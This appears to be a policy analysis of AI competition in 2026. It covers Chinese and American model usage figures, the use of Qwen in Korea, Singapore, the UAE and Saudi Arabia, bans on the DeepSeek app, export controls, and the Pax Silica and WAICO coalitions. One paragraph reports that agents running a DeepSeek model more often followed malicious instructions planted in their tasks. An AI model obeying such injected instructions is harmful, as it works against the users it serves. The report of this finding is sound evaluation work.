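No single figure shows whose models a country uses, but four measures each give part of the picture. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, estimates visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade-promotion council, gives download counts from Hugging Face. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (Global Times, 2026) gives a week's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) describes a study in which Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, examined models that Korean developers published.

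| Measure | Period | American models | Chinese models | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot website visits (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | About 93% | About 7% | Downloaded models and API use |
| Hugging Face downloads (CCPIT) | 2026, to mid-August | Google 418 million; Meta 227 million | Qwen 2,045 million | Closed models; whether anyone used the download |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter (Global Times) | August 3–9, 2026 | 9.17 trillion | 34.25 trillion | Purchases made directly from developers |
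| New derivatives from Korean accounts (Moon) | January–August 2026 | 35.9% | 49.3% | Closed models and unpublished work |

The website figures are the best evidence of which models ordinary people use, though they are more than a year old. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese sites' share of traffic rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, then fell back. Their share exceeded a fifth in 11 countries. They gained most in developing countries and in countries with close ties to Beijing.

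Download counts exaggerate China's lead in use, because software often fetches a model automatically each time a server starts or a programmer runs a test. Small models also account for most downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's August report, attributes 83 percent of all-time downloads to models with fewer than a billion parameters and 1 percent to those with more than 100 billion. One small model that helps search tools compare sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. The trend is more reliable than the totals. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that cumulative downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones by August 2025, and that the gap exceeded 400 million by March 2026.

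OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring real use, since they count the tokens that models process. But the American and Chinese totals add up to only 43 trillion tokens for the week, while Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* (2026) gives a total of 69 trillion. The rest may belong to models used too little to appear in the rankings, so the true American share could be well above 13 percent. Some of the Chinese total also comes from Chinese speakers. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that Chinese was the second most common language of prompts in a 2025 study of the platform.

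Tokens are not money, either. Wang and Siler-Evans put the price of Chinese models at a sixth to a quarter of their American rivals'. Even at a quarter, the Chinese tokens would have cost as much as

34.25 ÷ 4 ≈ 8.6 trillion

American ones, slightly fewer than developers bought that week. The prices are from 2025 and vary widely between models, but they show how China can lead in volume without leading in revenue.

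The Korean study is the most useful one on a single country. Chinese models were the base for 1.2 percent of new Korean derivatives in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025, while American models were the base for 79.5 percent in 2023. Qwen accounts for 864 of the roughly 910 Chinese-based derivatives in 2026, so Korean developers rely mainly on one Chinese company rather than on Chinese companies in general. The count includes many experiments and leaves out the use of closed models, such as a Korean bank paying for an American one.

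Cost explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) also reports that their output costs about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top models, but that a full benchmark run costs about a quarter as much. If output made up most of the bill, the Chinese models must have produced about 34 ÷ 4 = 8.5 times as many tokens to finish the same test, so token counts would overstate how much work they do. One company official told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic, where even a fourfold saving matters.

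Choosing a Chinese model is not necessarily a political act. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that American companies are increasingly interested in the same Chinese models. According to The AI Wire, developers built most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters on Chinese ones.

### State-backed models in Singapore and the Gulf

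AI Singapore, a government-funded program, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, which American models long handled poorly. It trained the first version from scratch and built later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of regional text. Qwen already covered many of the languages, and the new model could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore also kept its Gemma-based version available. In December 2025, Singapore helped found Pax Silica.

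The Emirati case is more surprising because Washington had pressed G42 to drop its Chinese suppliers. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and served on chips from Cerebras, an American company. Washington licensed G42's chip purchases anyway two months later. American officials evidently cared more about who had access to the chips than about where the model's weights came from.

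K2 Think also shows that a state with enough money can use Chinese weights temporarily and then replace them with its own. In January 2026 the university released a second version built on its own 70-billion-parameter base model. Most middle powers could not afford to train a base model for every new generation.

The Saudi company Humain has American chipmakers as partners but has also turned to a Chinese developer for a model. On September 3, 2026, it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model based on M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that the training added more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Humain already had an Arabic model, Allam, and its American partners include Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Three days before the announcement, Humain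 and AMD launched a product for companies that want to run AI without a large data center.

A Chinese analyst quoted by Liu says the arrangement gives the Saudi company infrastructure that it can control and upgrade. Humain can do both with the weights it now has. But it commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026), so Humain bought a service as well as using a free download. It may need MiniMax again for the next version unless its own engineers learn to do the work. If MiniMax trained the model on Humain's Nvidia chips, a Chinese company was working on hardware that Washington had licensed on security conditions, and if it used servers in China, the Arabic text went there.

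Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the model as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. No public American penalty is known to have followed.

### Japan's division by risk

Japanese companies have treated Chinese AI services differently from Chinese model weights. In early 2025, Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and other large companies restricted their employees' use of DeepSeek. Meanwhile, ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecom company KDDI, and ABEJA, a start-up supported by a government program, fine-tuned Qwen models for Japanese.

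Running such a model on a company's own servers suits lower-risk tasks such as translation, summaries and first drafts, where employees can catch mistakes and confidential text stays within the company. It is a harder choice for software that controls machinery or handles defense work. There are no reliable figures on how Japanese companies divide these tasks, so the fine-tuned models show that developers found Qwen useful, but not that Japanese industry depends on it.

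### South Korea's dispute over Chinese components

South Korea has tried hardest to keep Chinese weights out of its national models. In June 2025 its government began a contest to develop models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams and required them to train their own weights.

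In January 2026 the South Korean government eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, from its AI model competition for using a component of China's Qwen. Naver had used Qwen's vision encoder, which turns images into a form that a language model can process. It argued that the core of its model was its own and that reusing a proven part was normal engineering. Another contestant, Upstage, was accused of copying a model from China's Zhipu. Upstage published its training records, and its accuser apologized.

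Alibaba could not have withdrawn the encoder once Naver had it, so banning it did little to secure supply. The better argument for the rule is that Korean engineers need practice building every part if the country is to manage without foreign models later. A borrowed component may also have flaws that are hard to find. But a strict rule makes teams use scarce computing power to recreate parts that already work well.

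In August the government eliminated the start-up Motif from the contest, even though its model had scored 47 on an independent index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Motif objected, and the ministry defended its scoring. The three remaining teams expect a final cut to two in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

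The government also plans a second, much larger project to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports a public investment of 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips:

3.9 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 83 percent.

Most of the money for a Korean alternative to Chinese models would go to American hardware. Korean foundation models account for 14.9 percent of the new derivatives in the Rockbridge study, less than a third of Qwen's share. The government can exclude Qwen from a contest it funds, but developers outside the contest can still choose to use it.

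### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Many governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, mostly because its app sends users' questions and personal data to China.

| Government | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Italy | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025 |
| Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using the service in January 2025 |
| Australia | Ordered it off government devices in February 2025 |
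| South Korea | Several ministries blocked it in February 2025, and the privacy regulator suspended new app downloads until April |
| Germany | Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to remove the app |
| Czech Republic | Barred DeepSeek's products from state administration in July 2025 |

These measures did not stop private companies from running DeepSeek's weights on their own servers, where the main privacy objection doesn't apply. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning explicitly exempted open models that users run locally and that never contact DeepSeek's servers. Microsoft's president told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, although the company was already offering R1 to customers on its own cloud. India's finance ministry and technology minister had made a similar distinction in January 2025.

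Running a model locally leaves other risks in place. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center is part of the department that promotes American AI exports, so it has an interest in the result, but companies can repeat the test on the public weights more easily than they could on a closed model from either country.

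Small companies in Korea seem to distinguish less sharply between the Chinese app and the model weights. In the Rockbridge survey of 102 of them, which Lee also describes, 80.2 percent named data leaks as a concern about Chinese models, though that concern applies much more to the app than to weights run on a company's own server. The sample is too small to represent Korean business, but it suggests that distrust of the app also slows adoption of the weights.

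### How far Mistral reaches

The French company Mistral, Europe's leading alternative to American model developers, offers both open-weight and closed models. Governments that distrust both the United States and China have shown interest. France's armed forces have an agreement to use its models, and Singapore's defense ministry began working with it in 2025. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which Washington was pressing over lithography, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder.

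Mistral offers an alternative to American models but still depends on American chips. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s, and its planned data centers also use Nvidia chips. Washington could slow the company by limiting its access to hardware, though that would mean treating France much more harshly than it ever has. Mistral's open weights would remain usable in such a dispute, as would any other developer's.

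Mistral's reach outside Europe looks small. In the Rockbridge study, Chinese, American and Korean models account for 100 percent of new Korean derivatives, allowing for rounding. In a 2025 ranking of downloads of newer open models by country, France placed below Germany, which had only 2.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Neither figure covers Mistral's paid contracts with governments and large companies, which make up much of its business. Mistral is a credible third supplier for a French ministry, but Korean developers do not commonly use it as an alternative to Qwen.

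### American limits on the strongest models

American companies decided where to sell their models before the US government took an interest. OpenAI blocked API access from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. A majority Chinese-owned business in Singapore could therefore lose access to Anthropic's models while a Singaporean-owned business kept it.

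The government order of June 2026 affected allies too. It covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside," as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports, so a Korean engineer in California was treated like one in Seoul. Later that month, 35 countries signed an American declaration on the opportunities of AI. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said there that governments should not see AI mainly through "the lens of restriction," but he also defended careful releases as a way to protect partners from attacks. The two positions are compatible if the danger was a model that could break into computer systems, but partners had no say in when that danger justified cutting them off.

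By early July, Washington had restored access to Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to some trusted American organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Winter-Levy and colleagues wrote in October that the government had later removed the restrictions. Losing Mythos mattered more to governments because it specialized in finding software weaknesses, which they needed to find before attackers did. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears about foreign access accelerated Seoul's plans for its own cybersecurity model.

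A company that lost Fable could have switched to a Chinese model for everyday work, so the dependence view is stronger for the most capable systems than for AI in general. It is uncertain how many tasks need those systems, and the number changes with each release.

### Beijing's draft controls

China has also considered limiting foreign access to its models. In June and July 2026 its commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting access to the most advanced ones, The Straits Times reports. On October 16 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television described three thresholds for large models: training that took more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability.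 The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as core data.

Most models could still be exported freely under the proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal excludes technology already made public through open-source releases, so it could not restrict the Qwen models on Korean servers. Humain's 428-billion-parameter model is also far below the size threshold. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gained rights to release and license models abroad.

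The draft could restrict model weights but not services, the opposite of the foreign bans. Access through apps, websites and APIs would be exempt, while running a restricted model on local servers abroad could need permission, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Beijing could thus limit foreigners to using its best future models as hosted services, which many governments consider unsafe. It could also cut off that access, which it cannot do once weights are downloaded. Simplified licensing for open-source releases may make such limits rare in practice, and the government has an interest in keeping Chinese models popular.

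An American order can stop a closed service overnight, while a Chinese refusal to release new weights would leave existing systems running but falling behind over months. Companies that build on Chinese weights also face a risk from the United States. A Korean industry official told Lee that rising tension could bring sanctions on models from a particular country, which would disrupt businesses that depend on them.

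### Whether chips give more lasting influence than models

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick argue that American success in chips is undermining American aims in models. China has too few AI chips to serve the world's users, so American-owned data centers supply the missing capacity by renting it to inference providers, companies that run models for paying customers. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The researchers think this spreads Chinese influence and earns money for Chinese developers.

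The effect could grow. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide adoption lets developers improve Chinese models and build tools for them, which attracts more users. The 864 Korean derivatives of Qwen are a small example, since each one makes Qwen easier for the next Korean developer to adopt.

Supporters of the American export drive can reply that chips and cloud services give Washington more leverage over other states than models do. A company can replace Qwen with Gemma in days or weeks, but a country needs years to replace its Nvidia data centers and has few other sellers to choose from. Chips also wear out and become outdated, so buyers must keep seeking new export licenses. Nvidia and Amazon also earn money when a customer runs DeepSeek on their equipment.

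The reply is convincing about coercion. Washington has used chips to make G42 change suppliers and Malaysia police its data centers. Beijing has won no comparable concessions from users of Chinese model weights, which it cannot take back. But control over chips does not produce sales for OpenAI or Anthropic, or determine whose model answers a Saudi student's questions about Taiwan, and on those matters Bresnick and his co-authors have the better case.

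The argument is weaker on what would happen if American companies stopped hosting Chinese models. The weights are already public, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. If Washington told Amazon to drop DeepSeek, some customers would switch to American models, and others would move to a provider in another country that uses the same Nvidia chips. The loss to Chinese developers would depend on how many customers did each, which no existing measure shows.

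The American rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese customers but not Chinese models, so it does not settle whether buying American chips leads to using American models. A data center in Johor now needs a licence to rent a Chinese developer more than a small cluster for serving its model, but an American provider can serve the same weights from the same building without one. The rule may therefore lead American companies to host more of the Chinese models, which would give Washington more control over the service and give the models a wider network of sellers.

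Washington could go further and let licensed buyers run only approved models. To check compliance, it would need monitoring as intrusive as G42 has offered. It would also have to explain to Saudi Arabia and Singapore why their companies could not use software that American businesses download freely. The rule would give those governments their first strong reason to want Huawei's chips.

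## Whether a state can belong to both coalitions: Pax Silica and WAICO

Kazakhstan is the only state known to belong to both the American and Chinese AI coalitions. It joined them within three weeks in the summer of 2026, and neither power had publicly punished it by early December. The State Department says belonging to both is unacceptable, but neither coalition yet tells its members whose chips, cloud services or models to buy. US chip rules also don't depend on whether a country is a member of either coalition.

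### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in Washington on December 12, 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They signed a non-binding declaration on cooperation in critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to the Washington technology think tank ITIF (2026). India, the UAE, Qatar and the Netherlands had joined by then, and the European Commission had signed for the European Union in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

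In June the United States also gathered signatures from 35 countries for a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Its list of signatories is easy to confuse with Pax Silica's membership because the two overlap. Pax Silica members get access to shared investment projects, while the statement only expresses a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States. A government can sign the statement without joining the coalition, so 35 overstates the coalition's size.

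The San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026 goes further than either text. Its ten signatories are the countries that had signed the original declaration by the end of February. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they promised to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. They also promised to protect critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications systems, from hostile control and data exposure, and called for stronger enforcement of their own national rules.

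That language could eventually cause trouble for the UAE and Qatar, which both signed the declaration and have Huawei equipment in their mobile networks. For now, the declaration doesn't name China and leaves the details to working groups.

Most of Pax Silica's benefits are still only planned. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In August the department invited bids for the "Silicon Highway," a system that would use cryptography and AI to check cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs, starting in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million,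 but Bureaucracy Times found no confirmed winner by mid-November.

The Philippines has the most concrete project, a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. In May, the head of the government agency that controls the land said Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity. He said Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. The dispute suggests that members may face more demands from the terms of individual projects than from the declaration.

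### WAICO's founding treaty

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls these countries founding members. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

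Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, bringing the known total to 37. Fudan University names the eight as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the July ceremony.

WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica because it rests on a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the text article by article. The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organization's tasks include matching buyers with suppliers among the member states, training officials and engineers, supporting open-source software, and coordinating the members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Matching buyers with suppliers could become a sales channel for Chinese companies, which have far more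 AI products to offer than those of any other known member. But none of the provisions that Magliveras describes requires a member to buy Chinese technology or avoid American technology.

A council of all member states makes the decisions. It needs two-thirds of the members present and must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Suppose all 37 known signatories became full members. The quorum would be 25, and if only those 25 attended and all voted, 17 votes would be enough:

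37 × ⅔ ≈ 24.7, rounded up to 25;

25 × ⅔ ≈ 16.7, rounded up to 17.

Nothing in these rules gives China a veto, though its influence as host and founder will probably exceed its single vote.

Most governments must ratify the treaty as well as sign it to become full members. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with three members, which would defeat the purpose of founding an international organization. Full members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the council may adjust the dues for poorer countries. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

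| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 12, 2025, by seven countries | July 16, 2026, by 29 countries |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that takes effect after three ratifications |
| Known signatories | 25 in October 2026 | At least 37 |
| Duties | Political promises to cooperate; ten members have promised more on security | Annual dues after ratification |
| Benefits | Shared investment projects; planned faster customs clearance | Training; help in finding suppliers; a vote on common standards |
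| Leaving | A state can stop taking part | At least one year's notice |

### States outside both

Saudi Arabia, France and Canada had not signed the Pax Silica declaration by early December, and none of them is among WAICO's known signatories. Canada and Taiwan have observer status in Pax Silica. The European Union's signature binds France politically, but France has not signed individually, as Germany and Italy have.

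These countries do not appear to have lost access to American technology by staying out of Pax Silica. France and Canada can import Nvidia chips without a destination licence. Saudi Arabia needs one, but its state-backed company Humain received a licence a month before Pax Silica was created, covering 35,000 chips, and Washington is not known to have made Saudi membership a condition of further sales.

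### The State Department's draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter in which the State Department told partner governments to choose between the two coalitions. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the disclosure to August 14. The draft, addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, urged them to "choose deliberately." According to the Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post republished, the letter described signing Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." It added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It did not mention China by name.

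The draft had no date, and Reuters could not determine when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents." An American official who spoke anonymously told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways." China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests."

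It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. But in October it publicly took a similar position, ruling out partners that were "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives.

The draft letter objected to WAICO membership itself, a test Kazakhstan fails. The October statement objected instead to substantive engagement. That test could excuse a government that signed in Shanghai and then did little, and it could also apply to a government that never joined WAICO but adopted standards written there.

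Kazakhstan was the only one of the 25 Pax Silica members that had joined WAICO when the letter leaked. Most of the 35 governments therefore had no membership to give up, so the letter was probably meant to discourage others from joining. No other Pax Silica member is known to have signed WAICO's agreement since then, but this is weak evidence that the letter worked. Most of these members are close American partners that had shown little interest in WAICO, and the last known signatures by any country came two weeks before the leak.

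### Kazakhstan's American chips

Kazakhstan earns about half of its export income from oil and wants to use AI in government and develop it into a new export industry. The state reorganized quickly around this goal, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense and security think tank. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up an AI council in May 2025 and an AI ministry that autumn. An AI law took effect in January 2026, and in June the government adopted a national strategy that runs to 2029.

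Kazakhstan depends on American technology for most of its AI. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on weights from the American company Meta. Google has agreed to run a cloud site in Astana, the capital. Although Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO, its flagship models rely more on American developers than those of Saudi Arabia or Singapore, which are not members.

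The largest project is a group of data centers at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city in the north. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the national telecom company, Kazakhtelecom, signed framework agreements for the project with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will have 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's GB300 and newer Vera Rubin chips, with a planned investment of $10 billion. Construction has begun. On October 2 a Firebird company and two Kazakh partners signed an initial agreement to build a data center, and Madiyev plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

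These plans fit together, at least on paper. At about 2 kilowatts for each GB300, the power planned for 2027 could run

186,000 ÷ 2 = 93,000 chips,

or nearly the whole project. Vera Rubin chips may need more power, which would lower the number.

Delivery of the chips is less certain than construction of the buildings. A framework agreement does not oblige anyone to deliver, and exporting such chips to Kazakhstan has required an American licence since 2023. The order would be almost three times as large as the 35,000 chips that Washington first licensed for G42. No licence on the scale of the Ekibastuz project is publicly known.

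American law would also limit what Kazakhstan could do with the chips. The November 2026 threshold for renting computing power to Chinese companies without a further licence is about 200 GB300s. At Ekibastuz that would be

200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 percent

of the planned chips. Kazakhstan borders China and has cheap electricity, so Chinese companies would be natural customers. Washington can keep nearly all of the site out of their hands without saying a word about WAICO.

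### Why Kazakhstan signed twice

China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's technology, according to RUSI, though the full extent is less clear than on the American side. Kazakh mobile operators use Huawei equipment, and cities use Chinese-made surveillance cameras. The two countries' wider economic ties are much larger. China and Russia are Kazakhstan's two biggest trading partners. China buys Kazakh oil, gas, copper and uranium, and much of its rail freight to Europe crosses Kazakhstan. Snubbing Xi's new organization could have put some of China's goodwill at risk, while joining had almost no downside.

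Washington also stood to gain from Kazakhstan. In June, American officials celebrated it as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and a source of critical minerals. An American company had won a majority stake in a $1.1 billion tungsten project there in November 2025. The United States wants tungsten and cannot easily buy it elsewhere, because China dominates the supply and has restricted exports.

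Kazakhstan also wanted to help write the rules. According to RUSI, Tokayev told the Shanghai conference on July 17 that countries should do more than consume AI made elsewhere. Neither coalition alone would let Kazakhstan do this. WAICO offers a vote but cannot supply 100,000 advanced processors. Chips and investors are available through Pax Silica, which left Kazakhstan out of its most recent declaration.

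The conference calendar is a simpler explanation for the three-week gap between the two signatures than a single maneuver. Washington held its second Pax Silica summit in late June, Shanghai held its annual AI conference in mid-July, and Madiyev attended both and signed both documents. But the Kazakh government must have known about the second signature well before the ceremony. Tokayev sat beside Xi in Shanghai and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general, and governments settle such arrangements in advance, according to RUSI. It is not known whether anyone told Washington. Reuters reports that the double membership alarmed American officials afterward, which suggests that they had not agreed to it.

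Neither power has visibly punished Kazakhstan for belonging to both coalitions. It was still in both on October 22, and Firebird signed its data-center agreement seven weeks after the draft letter leaked. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did Germany, the Netherlands or the Philippines, so its absence does not look like a punishment. The delay to the supercomputer licence isn't evidence of punishment either, because it came in 2024, before either coalition existed. Beijing gave Tokayev a place of honor three weeks after his minister had signed in Washington.

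Kazakhstan's ties to both sides could be hurting it in ways that outsiders cannot see. American officials might be slowing a licence application for Ekibastuz, but licence decisions are confidential, so an outsider would see only a delay like those the UAE faced. Investors who fear such a delay might demand better terms. If Kazakhstan accepts these risks to keep its Chinese ties, it is hedging and not merely dealing with both sides.

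### Brazil's single membership

Brazil helped found WAICO but has not joined Pax Silica, so it has not tested the State Department's condition. It also had less goodwill in Washington to lose. In 2025 the United States put a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of President Trump.

Companies from both the United States and China have continued to build in Brazil. Microsoft announced 14.7 billion reais ($2.7 billion) for Brazilian cloud and AI infrastructure in 2024. In 2025 TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, announced a data-center project in Ceará state that it valued at more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion). WAICO membership has not required Brazil to favor TikTok over Microsoft.

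In November 2026, four months after Brazil signed in Shanghai, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil. The same rule covered Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, so the timing is weak evidence that the rule was a penalty. Brazil would be subject to it whichever coalition it belonged to, although American-owned buyers there, such as Microsoft, are exempt.

Brazil could still test whether a state can belong to both coalitions, because it has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, which the United States wants to buy from countries other than China. If the United States invited Brazil into Pax Silica without asking it to leave WAICO, it would be putting access to those minerals ahead of the principle in the draft letter.

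### Chinese grants and loans

China had been paying for AI projects abroad before it had an organization to join. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has counted AI-related Chinese grants and loans in 77 countries. The list of recipients is more than twice as long as WAICO's list of signatories. Even if every known signatory had received Chinese money, the number of recipients that have not signed would be at least

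77 − 37 = 40.

So receiving Chinese money has not reliably led countries to join WAICO, and Beijing doesn't seem to have required them to. WAICO is only a few months old, and the gap could close if more governments sign. The number of countries also doesn't show how much each received, since a small training grant counts as much as a large loan for a data center.

The number does show how widely Beijing has spread its offers. Pax Silica's planned $250 million fund, if shared equally, would give each of its 25 members $10 million, enough for only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips with their servers. The American inducement that matters is permission to buy the chips, which Washington grants separately. For a poor country with no prospect of a large chip order, a Chinese loan may be the only serious offer.

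### Whether membership decides who gets chips

The US chip controls in force since November 2026 are not generally lighter for members of Pax Silica than for members of WAICO, which suggests that Washington is not yet forcing states to choose between the two.

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO agreement | American licence for AI chips by destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Philippines | Signed | Not signed | No |
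| Singapore | Signed | Not signed | Yes, except for buyers with an American parent |
| UAE, Qatar | Signed | Not signed | Yes, with named exemptions in the UAE |
| Kazakhstan | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia | Not signed | Signed | Yes, except for buyers with an American parent |
| Kenya, South Africa | Not signed | Signed | No |

Exporters need a destination licence to send some chips to Qatar, but not to send the same chips to Kenya or South Africa, which Magliveras lists among WAICO's founders. As in Southeast Asia, the rules depend more on the risk that chips will be diverted than on which agreements a country has signed.

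The table cannot show how officials treat individual applications, where favoritism would be easiest to hide. Washington has already used chip licences to reward the UAE's help in the war with Iran, and it could reward loyalty to Pax Silica in the same way without changing the general rule.

The evidence that the choice is narrowing consists mostly of statements. The American position clearly hardened over eleven months, from a loose declaration that mentioned no rival, to a draft letter demanding a choice, and then to a public condition and a second declaration with working groups on security. But no government is known to have canceled a purchase, given up a supplier or lost a license because of membership in either coalition. The layered view still describes Kazakhstan better than the exclusivity view does, because the country buys American chips, uses Chinese network equipment and belongs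 to both coalitions.

Kazakhstan could also satisfy both powers without announcing a choice by delaying ratification of the WAICO agreement. Beijing could still regard it as a founder, while Kazakhstan could tell Washington that it had no part in the council's decisions. American officials could accept that claim under the October wording about substantive engagement. They would find it much harder to believe if Kazakhstan ratified the treaty, paid dues and adopted WAICO standards.

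The Ekibastuz licence is the best available test of whether WAICO membership affects chip supply, because the project is large, American-led and due to open in 2027. If Washington refused the chips and cited WAICO, or if Kazakhstan gave notice to leave WAICO shortly before an approval, staying out of WAICO would have become a condition of supply. A refusal that cited only the risk of diversion would show little, because Singapore faces the same concern. If Washington approved most of the 100,000 chips while Kazakhstan was an active WAICO member, that would show that the State Department's condition does not bind the officials who issue the licences.
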